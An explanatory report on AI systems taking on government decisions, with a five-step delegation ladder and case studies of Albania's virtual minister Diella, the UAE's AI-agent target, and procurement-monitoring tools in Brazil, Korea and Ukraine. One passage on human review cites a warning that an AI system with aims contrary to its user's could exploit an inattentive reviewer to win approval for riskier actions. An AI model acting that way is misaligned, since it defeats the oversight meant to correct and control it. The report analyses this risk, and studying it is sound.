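# Government by AI and Human–AI Merger: How Each Would Work and What Each Would Demand of Institutions

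## What rule by AI and merger with AI would mean

In AI-administered governance, AI systems make or carry out public decisions, from ruling on a single building permit to drafting law, under authority that people have delegated to them. Human–AI merger joins human and artificial cognition so closely that the two act as one agent, through an implant, an external device or a computer model of a brain. Both ideas respond to the prospect, which governments and AI companies now discuss openly, that AI systems may come to make better decisions than the people they serve.

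A related word, algocracy, means rule in which algorithms structure or make the decisions that bind people. Danaher's 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy* builds on work by the sociologist A. Aneesh, who compared markets, which steer people through prices, with bureaucracies, which use laws and regulations, and algocracies, which use algorithms. Danaher uses the word neutrally and excludes the case where computers seize power for their own ends. An algocracy in this sense can develop inside an ordinary ministry while all its officials remain in their posts.

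### A ladder of delegated authority

Delegation means giving an agent power to decide within limits while keeping the right to take that power back. Engineers have ranked degrees of delegation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Roehl, 2022) sorts automated government decisions into six types. Five levels are enough for most purposes, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a roads ministry wants to rebuild a stretch of highway and five firms have submitted bids.

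On step 1, AI advises. The official in charge of the tender asks a system to line up the bids, flag missing documents and point out any price that looks implausibly low. The official then ranks the firms and signs the award. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, places this at the simple end of government automation, where the system fetches and presents data for a public servant. The system still has some power, because the official sees the bids through its summary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats influence over the person with the right to decide as one way a system can have real consequences, whatever its formal permissions.

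At step 2, AI drafts the decision: it scores the bids, names a winner and writes the award letter, including the reasons. Nothing takes legal effect until the official signs, and the official may rewrite the letter or choose another firm. But signing takes only a minute, while departing from the draft now requires the official to build a case against it.

At step 3, AI decides and a person reviews. The system makes the award, and an official has, say, ten days to cancel it. Danaher borrows terms for these arrangements from the debate about military drones. With a human "in the loop", the machine acts only on a human command, as at steps 1 and 2. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody oversees the individual decision.

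Much depends on whether the review on step 3 is real. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says reviewers need adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse or stop the action. An official with two hundred awards to check before Friday lacks at least one of these. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat rubber-stamping as an unsolved design problem and warn that a system with aims contrary to its user's could exploit an inattentive reviewer to win approval for increasingly risky actions. Some systems also rely on factors too complex to put into human language, and Danaher argues that a person in the loop may then be unable to second-guess the result. A ministry may therefore believe it is on step 3 when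 in practice it has reached the next step.

On step 4, AI decides without review. The system publishes the tender, evaluates the bids, awards the contract and notifies the firms. Officials can read the logs afterwards. At the equivalent level of Feng and colleagues' scheme, the human is an "observer" whose only control is an emergency off-switch. They concede that there is a case for going this far when the material is too complex for the user to follow, because human intervention may then add errors the system would have avoided.

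Governments already use step 4 for routine matters. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) examines four areas of Danish administration. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), it reports that decision systems handle 70 to 80 per cent of decisions with no public servant involved, though this figure is tentative because two of the three systems were still being implemented. When a case calls for judgement or essential data are missing, the system passes it to an official and suggests how to proceed. In the fourth area, return to work after long illness, officials handle every case, and the system only compiles data and proposes procedural steps. One country, and sometimes one office, can therefore use several steps of the ladder at once.

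On step 5, AI sets the rules and goals. The system decides how much durability should count against price, whether the region needs a highway or a railway, and perhaps whether the money should go to roads at all. Most existing scales don't include this step. In the scheme by Feng and colleagues, even the most autonomous agent starts work at a user's request. On step 4 people no longer check the award, but they did choose what the system is for, and on step 5 they give up that choice too. This is a handoff, meaning a transfer of high-stakes decisions to AI systems that people can no longer fully check or may not be able to reverse. A handoff can also happen on a lower step if the decisions are grave enough and nobody can realistically take the power back.

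Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as a design decision, so a system's place on the ladder does not depend on how capable it is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a crude one do simple work unsupervised. Roehl's 2023 article cites a 2002 study of fully automated handling of minor traffic offences in the Netherlands, published twenty years before ChatGPT came out. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) distinguishes authority, which is what an agent may decide, from autonomy, which is how independently it decides in practice. A system that awards contracts may have authority over small ones only and still hold the passwords to the whole payment system, so written limits do little unless technical controls enforce them.

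### Doing a task, governing people, governing AI

Arguments about AI in government often fail to distinguish three activities. When a system calculates how thick the asphalt must be, it automates a task. When it awards the contract, it governs people. Roehl defines an administrative decision as a legally binding one that settles what is lawful for a specific person or firm in a specific case, and the award binds the four losing firms. When a system audits the bid-scoring system, or sets the level of risk at which that system must stop, it governs another AI. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) gives examples of this third activity from inside AI companies, such as setting the threshold at which a model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation, or deciding where a limited team of safety testers should look.

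In November 2026, during a dispute among AI company leaders over handing decisions to AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguished between giving AI tasks and letting it govern. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei rejected government by AI but saw large benefits in letting systems drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from beginning to end.

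The distinction is useful, but it doesn't always hold. Whoever writes an asphalt specification that rules out every firm except one has in effect awarded the contract. A ministry can also automate a hundred tasks, each of them harmless, and end up with no official who can explain how it chooses a road. A whole society could lose understanding in a similar way without any AI system holding office. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five, ten or twenty years people will no longer understand finance or politics.

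### Agents, discretion and the right to rule

A minister cannot read every bid and must rely on someone else to do it. This creates the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of making an agent serve the person who appointed it (the principal) when the agent knows more and may want something else. A consulting engineer who knows the bids better than the minister does may favour a friend's firm, and the minister may never find out. Caputo calls the gap in knowledge "information asymmetry" and the difference in aims "preference divergence", and observes that legislatures and courts have long faced both with expert agencies. They have remedies that do not require them to match the agency's expertise. In the United States, Congress must state a principle to guide the agency's use of its power, and courts can check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record, even when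 they cannot judge whether its decision was right.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its principals or the public intend. Those intentions can differ. A system perfectly aligned with a corrupt minister would steer the road contract to the minister's cousin. Alignment is also hard to confirm from outside. Caputo warns that people may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or to tell whether it serves their interests. But Caputo also thinks research into how AI models work internally could eventually show more about why a system acts than anyone can learn about a human official. Much of the argument over AI-administered governance depends on which of these expectations proves right.

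Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes that the rules allow. A ministry that must by law accept the lowest valid bid has almost none, while one that must seek the best value over thirty years has plenty, because someone has to decide what a quieter road surface is worth. Less discretion means that similar cases are treated alike, which is one of the attractions of automation, and that there is less room for favours. But some laws oblige an authority to consider individual circumstances, and Roehl explains that the authority may not then leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines when a case calls for it. According to Roehl and Crompvoets, the usual assumption is that automation best suits highly structured decisions with good data and little discretion. Large road contracts seldom involve decisions of this kind.

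Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. A firm that loses the tender may have a right of appeal on paper, but it can't contest the decision in practice if it can't find out how the system scored its bid, or if the road is finished before anyone hears the case.

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well, so people who agree on every fact about an AI system's performance can still disagree about whether it may govern them. Suppose the system picks the best of the five firms every time, but no bidder, official or judge can follow how. On the pure instrumentalist position that Danaher describes, good results make a procedure legitimate, so the awards stand. A pure proceduralist would reject them, because he or she values the way of deciding for its own sake, including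 whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher holds a mixed view, on which a society has to weigh better outcomes against lost understanding and participation.

### Three forms of merger

Merger would change human officials instead of replacing them. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people might "plug electrodes into our brains" or just become close friends with a chatbot. The possibilities in this range fall into three forms.

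- Close reliance on an external assistant means that a person consults an AI system so constantly, through a phone or a wearable device, that the person's thinking runs through both.
- A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both.
- Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would.

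An official with an implant would still sign the road contract, but would compare the five bids partly with their own brain and partly with software. The question of who advises and who decides would then arise again within one person.

### Who decides once AI is more capable than people

Government by AI and human–AI merger are both answers to the question of who should decide once AI systems are more capable than people, though the first seems a political subject and the second a medical or technical one. Danaher linked them more directly by examining merger as a possible remedy for algocracy, or government by algorithm. He considered whether personal AI assistants, implants and the uploading of minds could let citizens keep a part in government.

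One answer is that AI governs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, provided the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, and their values can change as they reflect. This is a case for step 5 of the ladder. The argument depends on how good the tests are, because a society that hands such decisions to a misaligned system may not get a second chance.

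Another answer is for humans to merge with AI. Altman argued in 2017 that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it is better to form one team. He called merger "probably our best-case scenario"; the alternative was that humanity would start digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. His argument assumes that the merged being would still be human in the ways people care about, and that the AI half would not make all the decisions.

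The remaining answer is that humans stay in charge and limit AI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, states as a principle for all nations that humans must always retain control over AI systems. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers required to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each threshold. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

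Critics of limits have a serious point about enforcement. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* contends that enforcing limits would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and it looks to merging people with machines as one way for humanity to keep its grasp on the world. OpenAI concedes that without shared standards, more careful developers would fall behind less careful ones.

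The answers can also be combined. Altman now says that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow, and successful merger might help them grow. Danaher found fault with each remedy on its own. He thought the most viable course might be to permit by law only systems that people can review and also to enhance the reviewers, but he doubted that the enhancement technology would arrive in time.

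## What governments have already handed to AI systems

Governments have given AI systems plenty of routine work but few openly acknowledged powers. The Danish systems that settle most illness-benefit and farm-subsidy cases without an official's involvement are on step 4 of the ladder, but they are simply called "decision systems". By contrast, Albania's prime minister gave a chatbot the title of minister in September 2025 and assigned it to clean up public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services. More than a year later, Albania was only about to start building the procurement system in which the chatbot would do that job. The United Arab Emirates has set a target of moving half of federal services and operations to AI agents within two years.

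### Albania's virtual minister

Diella launched on 19 January 2025 as an assistant with a voice and a face on e-Albania, the portal where residents get public services and documents, according to the government's account reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, according to El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). By September 2025 the government counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal. By November 2026 the totals had passed 3 million interactions and reached 160,000 documents, as reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, and version 4.0 could help users complete a service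 as well as find it.

This is the part of Diella that exists and that people use. When a resident requests a sealed document that only reproduces an entry in a public register, the chatbot automates a task, since the state has already made any decision involved. It may look like step 4 because the resident can get the document without meeting an official.

In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts. He had been in office for more than twelve years and had won that year's election on a promise of full EU membership by 2030, for which the EU demands progress against corruption. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) records his claims that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free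 from corruption". His reasoning was also about kinship, since software has no relatives to favour. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), Rama describes Albania as a country of cousins, where everybody knows somebody and fair dealing is therefore hard.

Parliament ratified the new government on 18 September. During the session, a pre-recorded video showed Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, promising decisions free of favouritism and nepotism. Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over the prime minister, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026).

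Diella's legal role was much more limited than the ceremony suggested. Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September, named Rama prime minister, appointed his cabinet, and made him responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence. Diella received no ministry building, staff or budget. Rama told the public that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to it, not final decisions.

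That reassurance is hard to reconcile with Rama's promise of perfectly clean tenders. If an official still makes the award, as on steps 1 and 2, a tender can be no more honest than that official, however good the system's analysis is. Only a system that makes the decision, or whose findings an official cannot quietly set aside, could come close to fulfilling the promise, and then somebody would have to answer for its mistakes. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if this minister made an error or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

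Outside experts could not establish how capable Diella was. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist interviewed by DW, saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker and did not know whether anyone had trained it as an independent system. There was also some doubt about whom it was meant to serve. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) quotes a joke Rama made when he took the avatar to a conference in Berlin in October 2025, that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". A system that oversees government contracts has to serve the public even when the government would prefer otherwise.

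### The prosecution of AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, obtained measures against eight people and placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that SPAK suspected the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. The two businessmen alleged to lead the group evaded arrest until 2026, when French police caught one in July and Albanian police arrested the other in August.

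The prosecutors examined 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about 59 million euros. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that they accuse the group of choosing the winners in advance, inflating prices and steering millions of euros to connected firms. They also allege that it used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints, and in one case held a businessman captive and threatened him to make him abandon his challenge. AKSHI had classified some of the procedures as state secrets, so outsiders had little chance of noticing. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than 40 million euros, though an appeals court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for.

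No court has convicted any of the accused. In August 2026, the suspects had been charged but not yet indicted, according to IntelliNews, which relied on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The tenders in question did not include the contracts for Diella's development. A year after the appointment, El País Uruguay reported no sign that anyone had used the Diella platform itself to commit irregularities.

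The case therefore doesn't show whether the software works. It matters for the plan to put the software in charge of tenders because AKSHI's staff can presumably change how the system behaves and what it records. People who maintain an AI system can be bribed, even though the system itself cannot. If threats like those alleged keep a better bidder away, a system that scores bids cannot detect it.

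In a separate case, SPAK accused the deputy prime minister, who also ran the infrastructure and energy ministry, of violating equality in public tenders. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court barred her from exercising her functions. Rama criticised the ruling and refused to have parliament lift her immunity. During Diella's first months as the minister meant to make tenders honest, prosecutors were pursuing both the head of the agency that ran it and one of the most senior human ministers for alleged tender offences.

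### A procurement role still on paper

Diella's procurement role hardly advanced. In March 2026 Rama conceded that Albanian procurement still fell short of EU standards, and NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that he set 2027 as the deadline for modernising it with AI. In September 2026, almost a year after Diella's appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its part in public tenders remained unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development, with its technical specifications only just drafted.

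The news site Charter 97 (2026), however, reports that analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they still called Albania's overall compliance with EU standards in this area "problematic". A system whose specifications were barely complete in September 2026 could hardly have improved tenders nine months earlier. The analysts may have had a simpler tool in mind or credited Diella with the effects of other reforms. Kashta's account deserves more weight because she runs the agency concerned and had good reason to report any progress.

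Albania had also made other procurement reforms. In a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without an open call, had fallen from 31 per cent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the previous year. In 2025, by his figures, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts drew only one bid, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union. Rama is a politician who chose which figures to present, and the AKSHI allegations describe how a group can fix a formally competitive tender. Still, the improvement happened almost entirely before Diella became a minister, so crediting AI with cleaner tenders would require evidence of a change beyond this trend.

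### Who answers for Diella

The decrees of September 2025 named no individual as legally responsible for decisions that Diella might make, and people who objected to it had to work out whom to hold accountable. The actor Anila Bisha, who had lent her face and voice to the e-Albania assistant, sued in February 2026 over their use for a minister. She said her contract did not cover that use and asked the court to suspend Diella. Her suit named the Council of Ministers, a state-owned company, AKSHI and Rama personally. The government called the suit meaningless and denied any misuse.

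Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to remove the virtual minister from the two decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

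The court rejected the challenge without ruling on its substance. As 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) explains, the judges held that the disputed clauses were addressed only to the prime minister and set no general rule, so the court could not review them as it reviews laws. A fifth of the members of parliament also could not bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court therefore did not confirm that Diella's appointment is constitutional.

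The majority nonetheless found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers. It described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently, and serves as a tool for processing procurement data faster. The judges also stated a general principle that public powers belong to the bodies and officials that the constitution and the law assign them to, and that using a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace such a power. The official who holds the power remains responsible for anything done through an AI system and may not use the technology as an excuse.

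Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court set conditions for any public body that wants to use AI. The use must have a clear and predictable legal basis, especially where the output could affect people's rights or obligations. Institutions must guarantee human oversight, cybersecurity, data protection and safeguards against discrimination, and they must be able to suspend the system if its data may have been manipulated.

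On this reasoning, steps 1 and 2 of the ladder are open to Albanian ministries. Step 4 looks doubtful, at least until parliament passes a law allowing it, because an official who never sees the decision can hardly be said to exercise the power. It is unclear how firmly the principle binds, since the court stated it in a case it declined to decide on the merits. One judge who agreed with the result objected that the majority had gone further than necessary, because its finding that the clauses contained no general rule was enough to dismiss the request.

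Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have decided the case on its merits, and they held that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, the government could not dismiss the title as a matter of image or political taste, because it conflicts with the law on how the state administration is organised. The majority and the dissenters agree that software cannot be a minister, but they differ over whether calling it one does any legal harm. The majority's answer has the practical advantage that a losing bidder knows to sue the authority that signed the contract. But that authority may have relied on an analysis by AKSHI that it cannot check, and AKSHI itself escapes scrutiny.

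### Gjoni and the manual audit

On 17 November 2026, eight days after the court published its reasons, the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which a specialised body buys on behalf of the ministries. At the presentation, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, as 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports. Gjoni is to handle specific procurement processes, while Diella oversees and administers the procedures. Rama did not say whether or how the two systems would check each other.

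His speech gave the fullest description so far of what Diella is supposed to do. Each firm will have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders will no longer have to collect certificates from one office after another. Diella is also meant to supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the methods for examining and evaluating bids. According to the government's summary, technology will support every step of the process and people will still make the decisions. Rama said Albania was now ready to start building the system.

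The virtual file is step 1 on the ladder. It may turn out to be the most useful part of the plan, since it removes a burden on every honest bidder. Work on specifications and price ceilings would probably be step 2. It deserves more caution than the word "support" suggests, because a specification can determine who wins a tender before anyone bids. Rama wants to go further. In 24 Orë's *Rama*, he describes procurement carried out entirely by AI as a dream of his, complicated but under way. That would be step 4, and he has not explained how it fits with the pledge that people will decide, or with the court's ruling.

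Rama also promised that people would be able to check the process by hand. According to Albeu, he expects that losing firms will at first want to "check every single page of the process" and will later come to believe that the winners deserved to win. He said the process would not end "on Diella's screen" and that anyone with concerns could follow it.

This concession makes the system's decisions easier to contest and is a better safeguard than the avatar's assurances of impartiality, but its value will depend on details that the government has yet to publish. A firm that reads the whole tender file may still not learn why the system rated its bid as risky, unless the file includes the data and weights behind the rating. The firm also has to dare to complain. If the allegations in the AKSHI case are true, several firms had the right to complain and good grounds to do so, but gave up because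 somebody threatened them. And if the auditors are to be the losing bidders, the arrangement will catch little in tenders with a single bidder, which by Rama's figures are almost a quarter of the total.

### The United Arab Emirates: a target of half

In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates set a target of moving 50 per cent of federal services and operations within two years to AI agents, which are systems that carry out work of several steps by themselves. In May it approved the services for the first phase. The deadline is spring 2028, so the 50 per cent is a goal and doesn't measure what agents do today.

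The percentage does not measure how much authority the agents will have. An agent that renews a trade licence once the fee has arrived and the documents match could work on step 4 without much controversy, because the rules leave it almost no discretion. An agent that assembles the file for an official would be on step 1. An agent that refuses somebody a residence permit would be governing a person, who would need reasons and a way to appeal. All three could count equally towards the target. Departments will sensibly begin with the simple services. Near the deadline, they may be tempted to drop human review where it still catches mistakes, because a service that needs an official at every stage looks less like one that has moved to AI.

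The country has also brought AI into lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose AI system is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings, administrative procedures and public services, track the effects of legislation and suggest amendments. The government expected this to cut the time it takes to make a law by up to 70 per cent.

AI drafting remains on step 2 as long as ministers and rulers approve each text. But a statute is harder to check than a contract award. A minister can easily see which firm a system has picked, whereas a bill contains hundreds of small choices about definitions, exceptions and deadlines, some of which will decide cases nobody foresaw. A system that proposes which laws to change also influences what the cabinet discusses, so it is closer to step 5 than its drafting role suggests. In many countries an elected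 legislature would review the text line by line. The UAE's Federal National Council, half of whose members are appointed, has only an advisory role, so more of the checking falls to the executive that commissioned the draft.

The UAE has also given AI a role in government, but described that role more exactly than Albania did. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Because its role is advisory, it belongs on step 1. The minister responsible for artificial intelligence, a post the country created in 2017, is a human.

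### Titles and powers

In these cases, a system's title is a poor guide to its power. Albania's Diella has the highest rank that any government has claimed for an AI system but takes no part in awarding contracts, while the Danish systems are classed as office software but determine whether people get money. A citizen could learn more about where AI already governs by asking which letters are sent without an official reading them than by looking at the list of ministers.

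This pattern exists because a title is easy to grant and attracts attention abroad, while real delegation in procurement requires finished specifications, reliable registers, a legal basis and an agency that people trust. Albania has been short of several of these. Automating simple benefits requires less because the law already fixes most of the outcome. The pattern may not last, since Albania's target for its procurement reform is 2027 and the UAE's for its agents is 2028. Either country could then have systems whose powers match or exceed their descriptions.

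By that time both will need clearer rules on responsibility. The Albanian court's rule, that the competent official is always responsible, works well at steps 1 and 2, where the official can read the draft and reject it. At step 4 it would make officials liable for thousands of decisions they never saw. A government that wants to go that far would have to say in advance who pays when the system is wrong, who can switch it off, and what the agency that maintains it owes to the people it affects. Albania appointed its minister first and left those questions to a court, which settled only some of them.

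## How AI can reduce corruption, and how far it has

The economist Robert Klitgaard described corruption as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. An official can sell an approval when nobody else can grant it, the rules leave the official free to refuse it, and nobody is likely to find out. The formula is only a rough guide to where corruption will arise, since its terms can't be measured in common units and added up. But it helps to sort uses of AI by how they might reduce corruption, since a chatbot that explains licence rules would do so differently from a program that scans contracts for fraud.

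### The clerk, the committee and the auditor

Suppose a shopkeeper needs a permit and only one clerk issues them. The clerk can hold up the application until the shopkeeper pays a bribe. A website that grants the permit as soon as the documents match prevents this. The state still has a monopoly on permits, but no individual official controls access to them. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, cites several studies from 2008 to 2014 that found that putting public services online lowered the risk of corruption. These studies are the best support for the claim that digitisation reduces petty bribery, but they predate today's AI, so much of the benefit may come from an ordinary web form.

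AI can help where officials take advantage of applicants who don't know the rules. In Peru, the conservation group WWF runs a chatbot, Justina del Mar, which tells small-scale fishers over WhatsApp what inspections and licences require and where to report abuse. An inspector will find it harder to invent a fee if the fisher can look up the real one. U4 describes the chatbot's purpose but does not report whether fishers now pay fewer bribes.

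Discretion matters most when a committee scores bids. A committee that can award 30 points out of 100 for "quality of approach" can give them to a friend's firm. Software that applies the same published weights to every bid narrows this discretion, though whoever sets the weights still has it. Accountability depends on the chance of getting caught, and governments are short of staff to catch people. Brazil's comptroller general, the federal government's internal auditor, has about 1,157 audit staff and faces some 500 new tender notices a day. Most anti-corruption AI is therefore designed to help auditors decide where to look.

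### One tender, from drafting to payment

The roads ministry that wants to rebuild its highway could use AI at nearly every stage, starting with drafting the tender. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement*, which lists 37 government uses, reports that Tempe, Arizona, has piloted a tool that writes the description of the work, the evaluation criteria and the questions for bidders. Brazil's Alice tool scans tenders for irregularities, including clauses that favour one firm. It also compares prices with those the government has paid before, allowing for quantity and location, which can expose an inflated estimate.

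When the ministry publishes the tender, AI can help more firms find it. Ukraine's procurement platform, Prozorro, predicts the correct product code from the tender's description, and a Paraguayan tool picks out tenders that suit small companies. With more bidders, it is harder for a few regular suppliers to divide the contracts among themselves. Once the bids arrive, software can check each firm against lists of barred suppliers or look for hidden ties between competitors. A British system called SNAP looks for these ties by mapping networks of related companies and people.

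Few governments let AI choose who wins a public contract. Of the systems on the Open Contracting Partnership's list, only South Africa's scores suppliers for the award itself. Estonia's procurement chatbot resolves 83 per cent of routine queries, but its designers chose not to let it make decisions.

After a contract is awarded, a pilot in San Antonio, Texas, checks it for payment terms and renewal dates, and a Finnish bot checks that invoices are complete and correctly formatted. The Finnish check would not catch a correctly formatted invoice for work that was never done. Satellite images can help detect such fraud, and investigators have used them to look for corruption in road building. But the delivery stage gets little attention overall. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of procurement platforms in which 54 per cent of AI functions supported planning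 and preparation, 31 per cent supported tendering, and only 4 per cent supported the supply of what the government had bought.

### Alice and the value of an alert

*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and two colleagues on the comptroller's staff, describes how the Brazilian system works. Alice collects tenders from the main government purchasing sites and runs 37 automated tests on them. Some tests search the text for suspicious wording, while others compare the bidders' details with official records, drawing on 46 databases in all. Alice emails the results to more than 900 people in 312 public bodies and opens a task in the comptroller's audit system for the most serious alerts. An auditor must then confirm or reject each suspicion.

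The main benefit is speed. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as eight days, compared with an average of 400 for a conventional one. Auditors can therefore step in before the ministry signs the contract, when it can still correct the tender instead of trying to recover the money later, which is much harder.

OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice* reports that in 2023 Alice analysed 190,923 purchases and its alerts led to 203 audits, roughly one for every 940 purchases. The audits covered contracts worth 27 billion reais, or more than US$4.5 billion. This sum is often quoted, but nobody has shown that the money was stolen or that the audits saved it.

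The savings are much smaller. The regional newspaper Jornal Panorama Minas reports that 206 audits in 2024 covered purchases worth 25.57 billion reais, and that the completed ones saved 257 million reais. That is about 1 per cent of the value covered, though the unfinished audits may add to it. From 2019 to 2022, public bodies suspended or cancelled bids worth 9.7 billion reais after alerts, but the comptroller, CGU, counted only 1.3 billion as a financial benefit under its own method. For 2025, CGU credits Alice with contributing to 70 benefits worth 2.98 billion reais, but does not separate the tool's contribution from that of the people who used it.

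Savings do not always mean that somebody was corrupt. In one case, an alert led auditors to examine the budget for a road project, and the federal managers adjusted it. They may have stopped a fraud or corrected an arithmetic mistake. Either would save taxpayers money, but only a stopped fraud would be evidence about corruption.

### BRIAS and the hunt for cartels

Since 2006, South Korea's competition authority, the Fair Trade Commission, has used the Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) to look for bid rigging in data from public tenders. In bid rigging, firms that should compete secretly agree who will win and at what price. They can do this without bribing anyone, although an official who leaks information or restricts who can bid makes it easier.

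Korea's submission to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) sets out the scoring for ordinary purchases of goods and services. Each tender can receive up to 100 points. A tender gets 40 points if the winning price is at least 99 per cent of what the buyer expected to pay, and 35 if it is between 98 and 99 per cent, because real competition usually pushes the price lower. When a tender scores above 85, the system examines other tenders for the same product over the past three years. The tender itself then counts for 70 per cent of the final score and this history for 30 per cent. An officer then adds information such as the relationship between the bidders and decides whether to open a case.

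This is closer to a weighted checklist than to the "sophisticated AI models" that the Open Contracting Partnership describes. In the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), Korea outlines an upgrade scheduled for 2026 that would add more advanced methods, including a better way to group similar products and an analysis of the networks between firms.

The checklist has nonetheless led to fines worth nearly 40 times its maintenance cost over seven years, according to the Open Contracting Partnership, which puts its workload at about 60,000 cases a year. The commission's own count for 2023 was lower, at 40,170 tenders, according to Son (2025) in *Recent Competition Policies and Cases on Bid Rigging in Korea*, but a legal change that December brought in many more public bodies.

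Proven cases are few by comparison. BRIAS uncovered only three between 2006 and September 2015, and the commission rebuilt it in 2018. Over the next four years it screened almost 114,000 tenders. The commission opened 26 investigations from these and imposed fines in nine, totaling 13.4 billion won (roughly US$9 million at the 2025 exchange rate). Korea's 2026 submission to the OECD reports ten cases in eight years, which suggests either that the pace has slowed or that the commission now counts cases differently.

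The number of Korean tenders scoring 85 or more fell from 1,227 in 2017 to 297 in 2021, but this probably doesn't mean that collusion fell. The commission attributes the drop to the rebuilt scoring, which uses different indicators for different kinds of tender and so raises fewer false alarms.

### Ukraine's outside monitors and China's plan

Ukraine, unlike Brazil and Korea, gives outsiders a large role in checking tenders. Government and civil society groups developed Prozorro together, and its public analysis pages let anyone study prices, buyers and warning signs. Dozorro, a monitoring system that Transparency International Ukraine built on top of Prozorro, uses machine learning to identify risky tenders.

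To train the model, 20 experts judged about 3,500 tenders as risky or not, without seeing the amounts or the buyers' names. The designers avoided a fixed list of warning signs because corrupt officials could learn it and work around it. Because the model learned from the experts' judgments, it tends to miss what they miss. It sends high-risk tenders to civil society organisations, which examine them and contact the buyer or the police.

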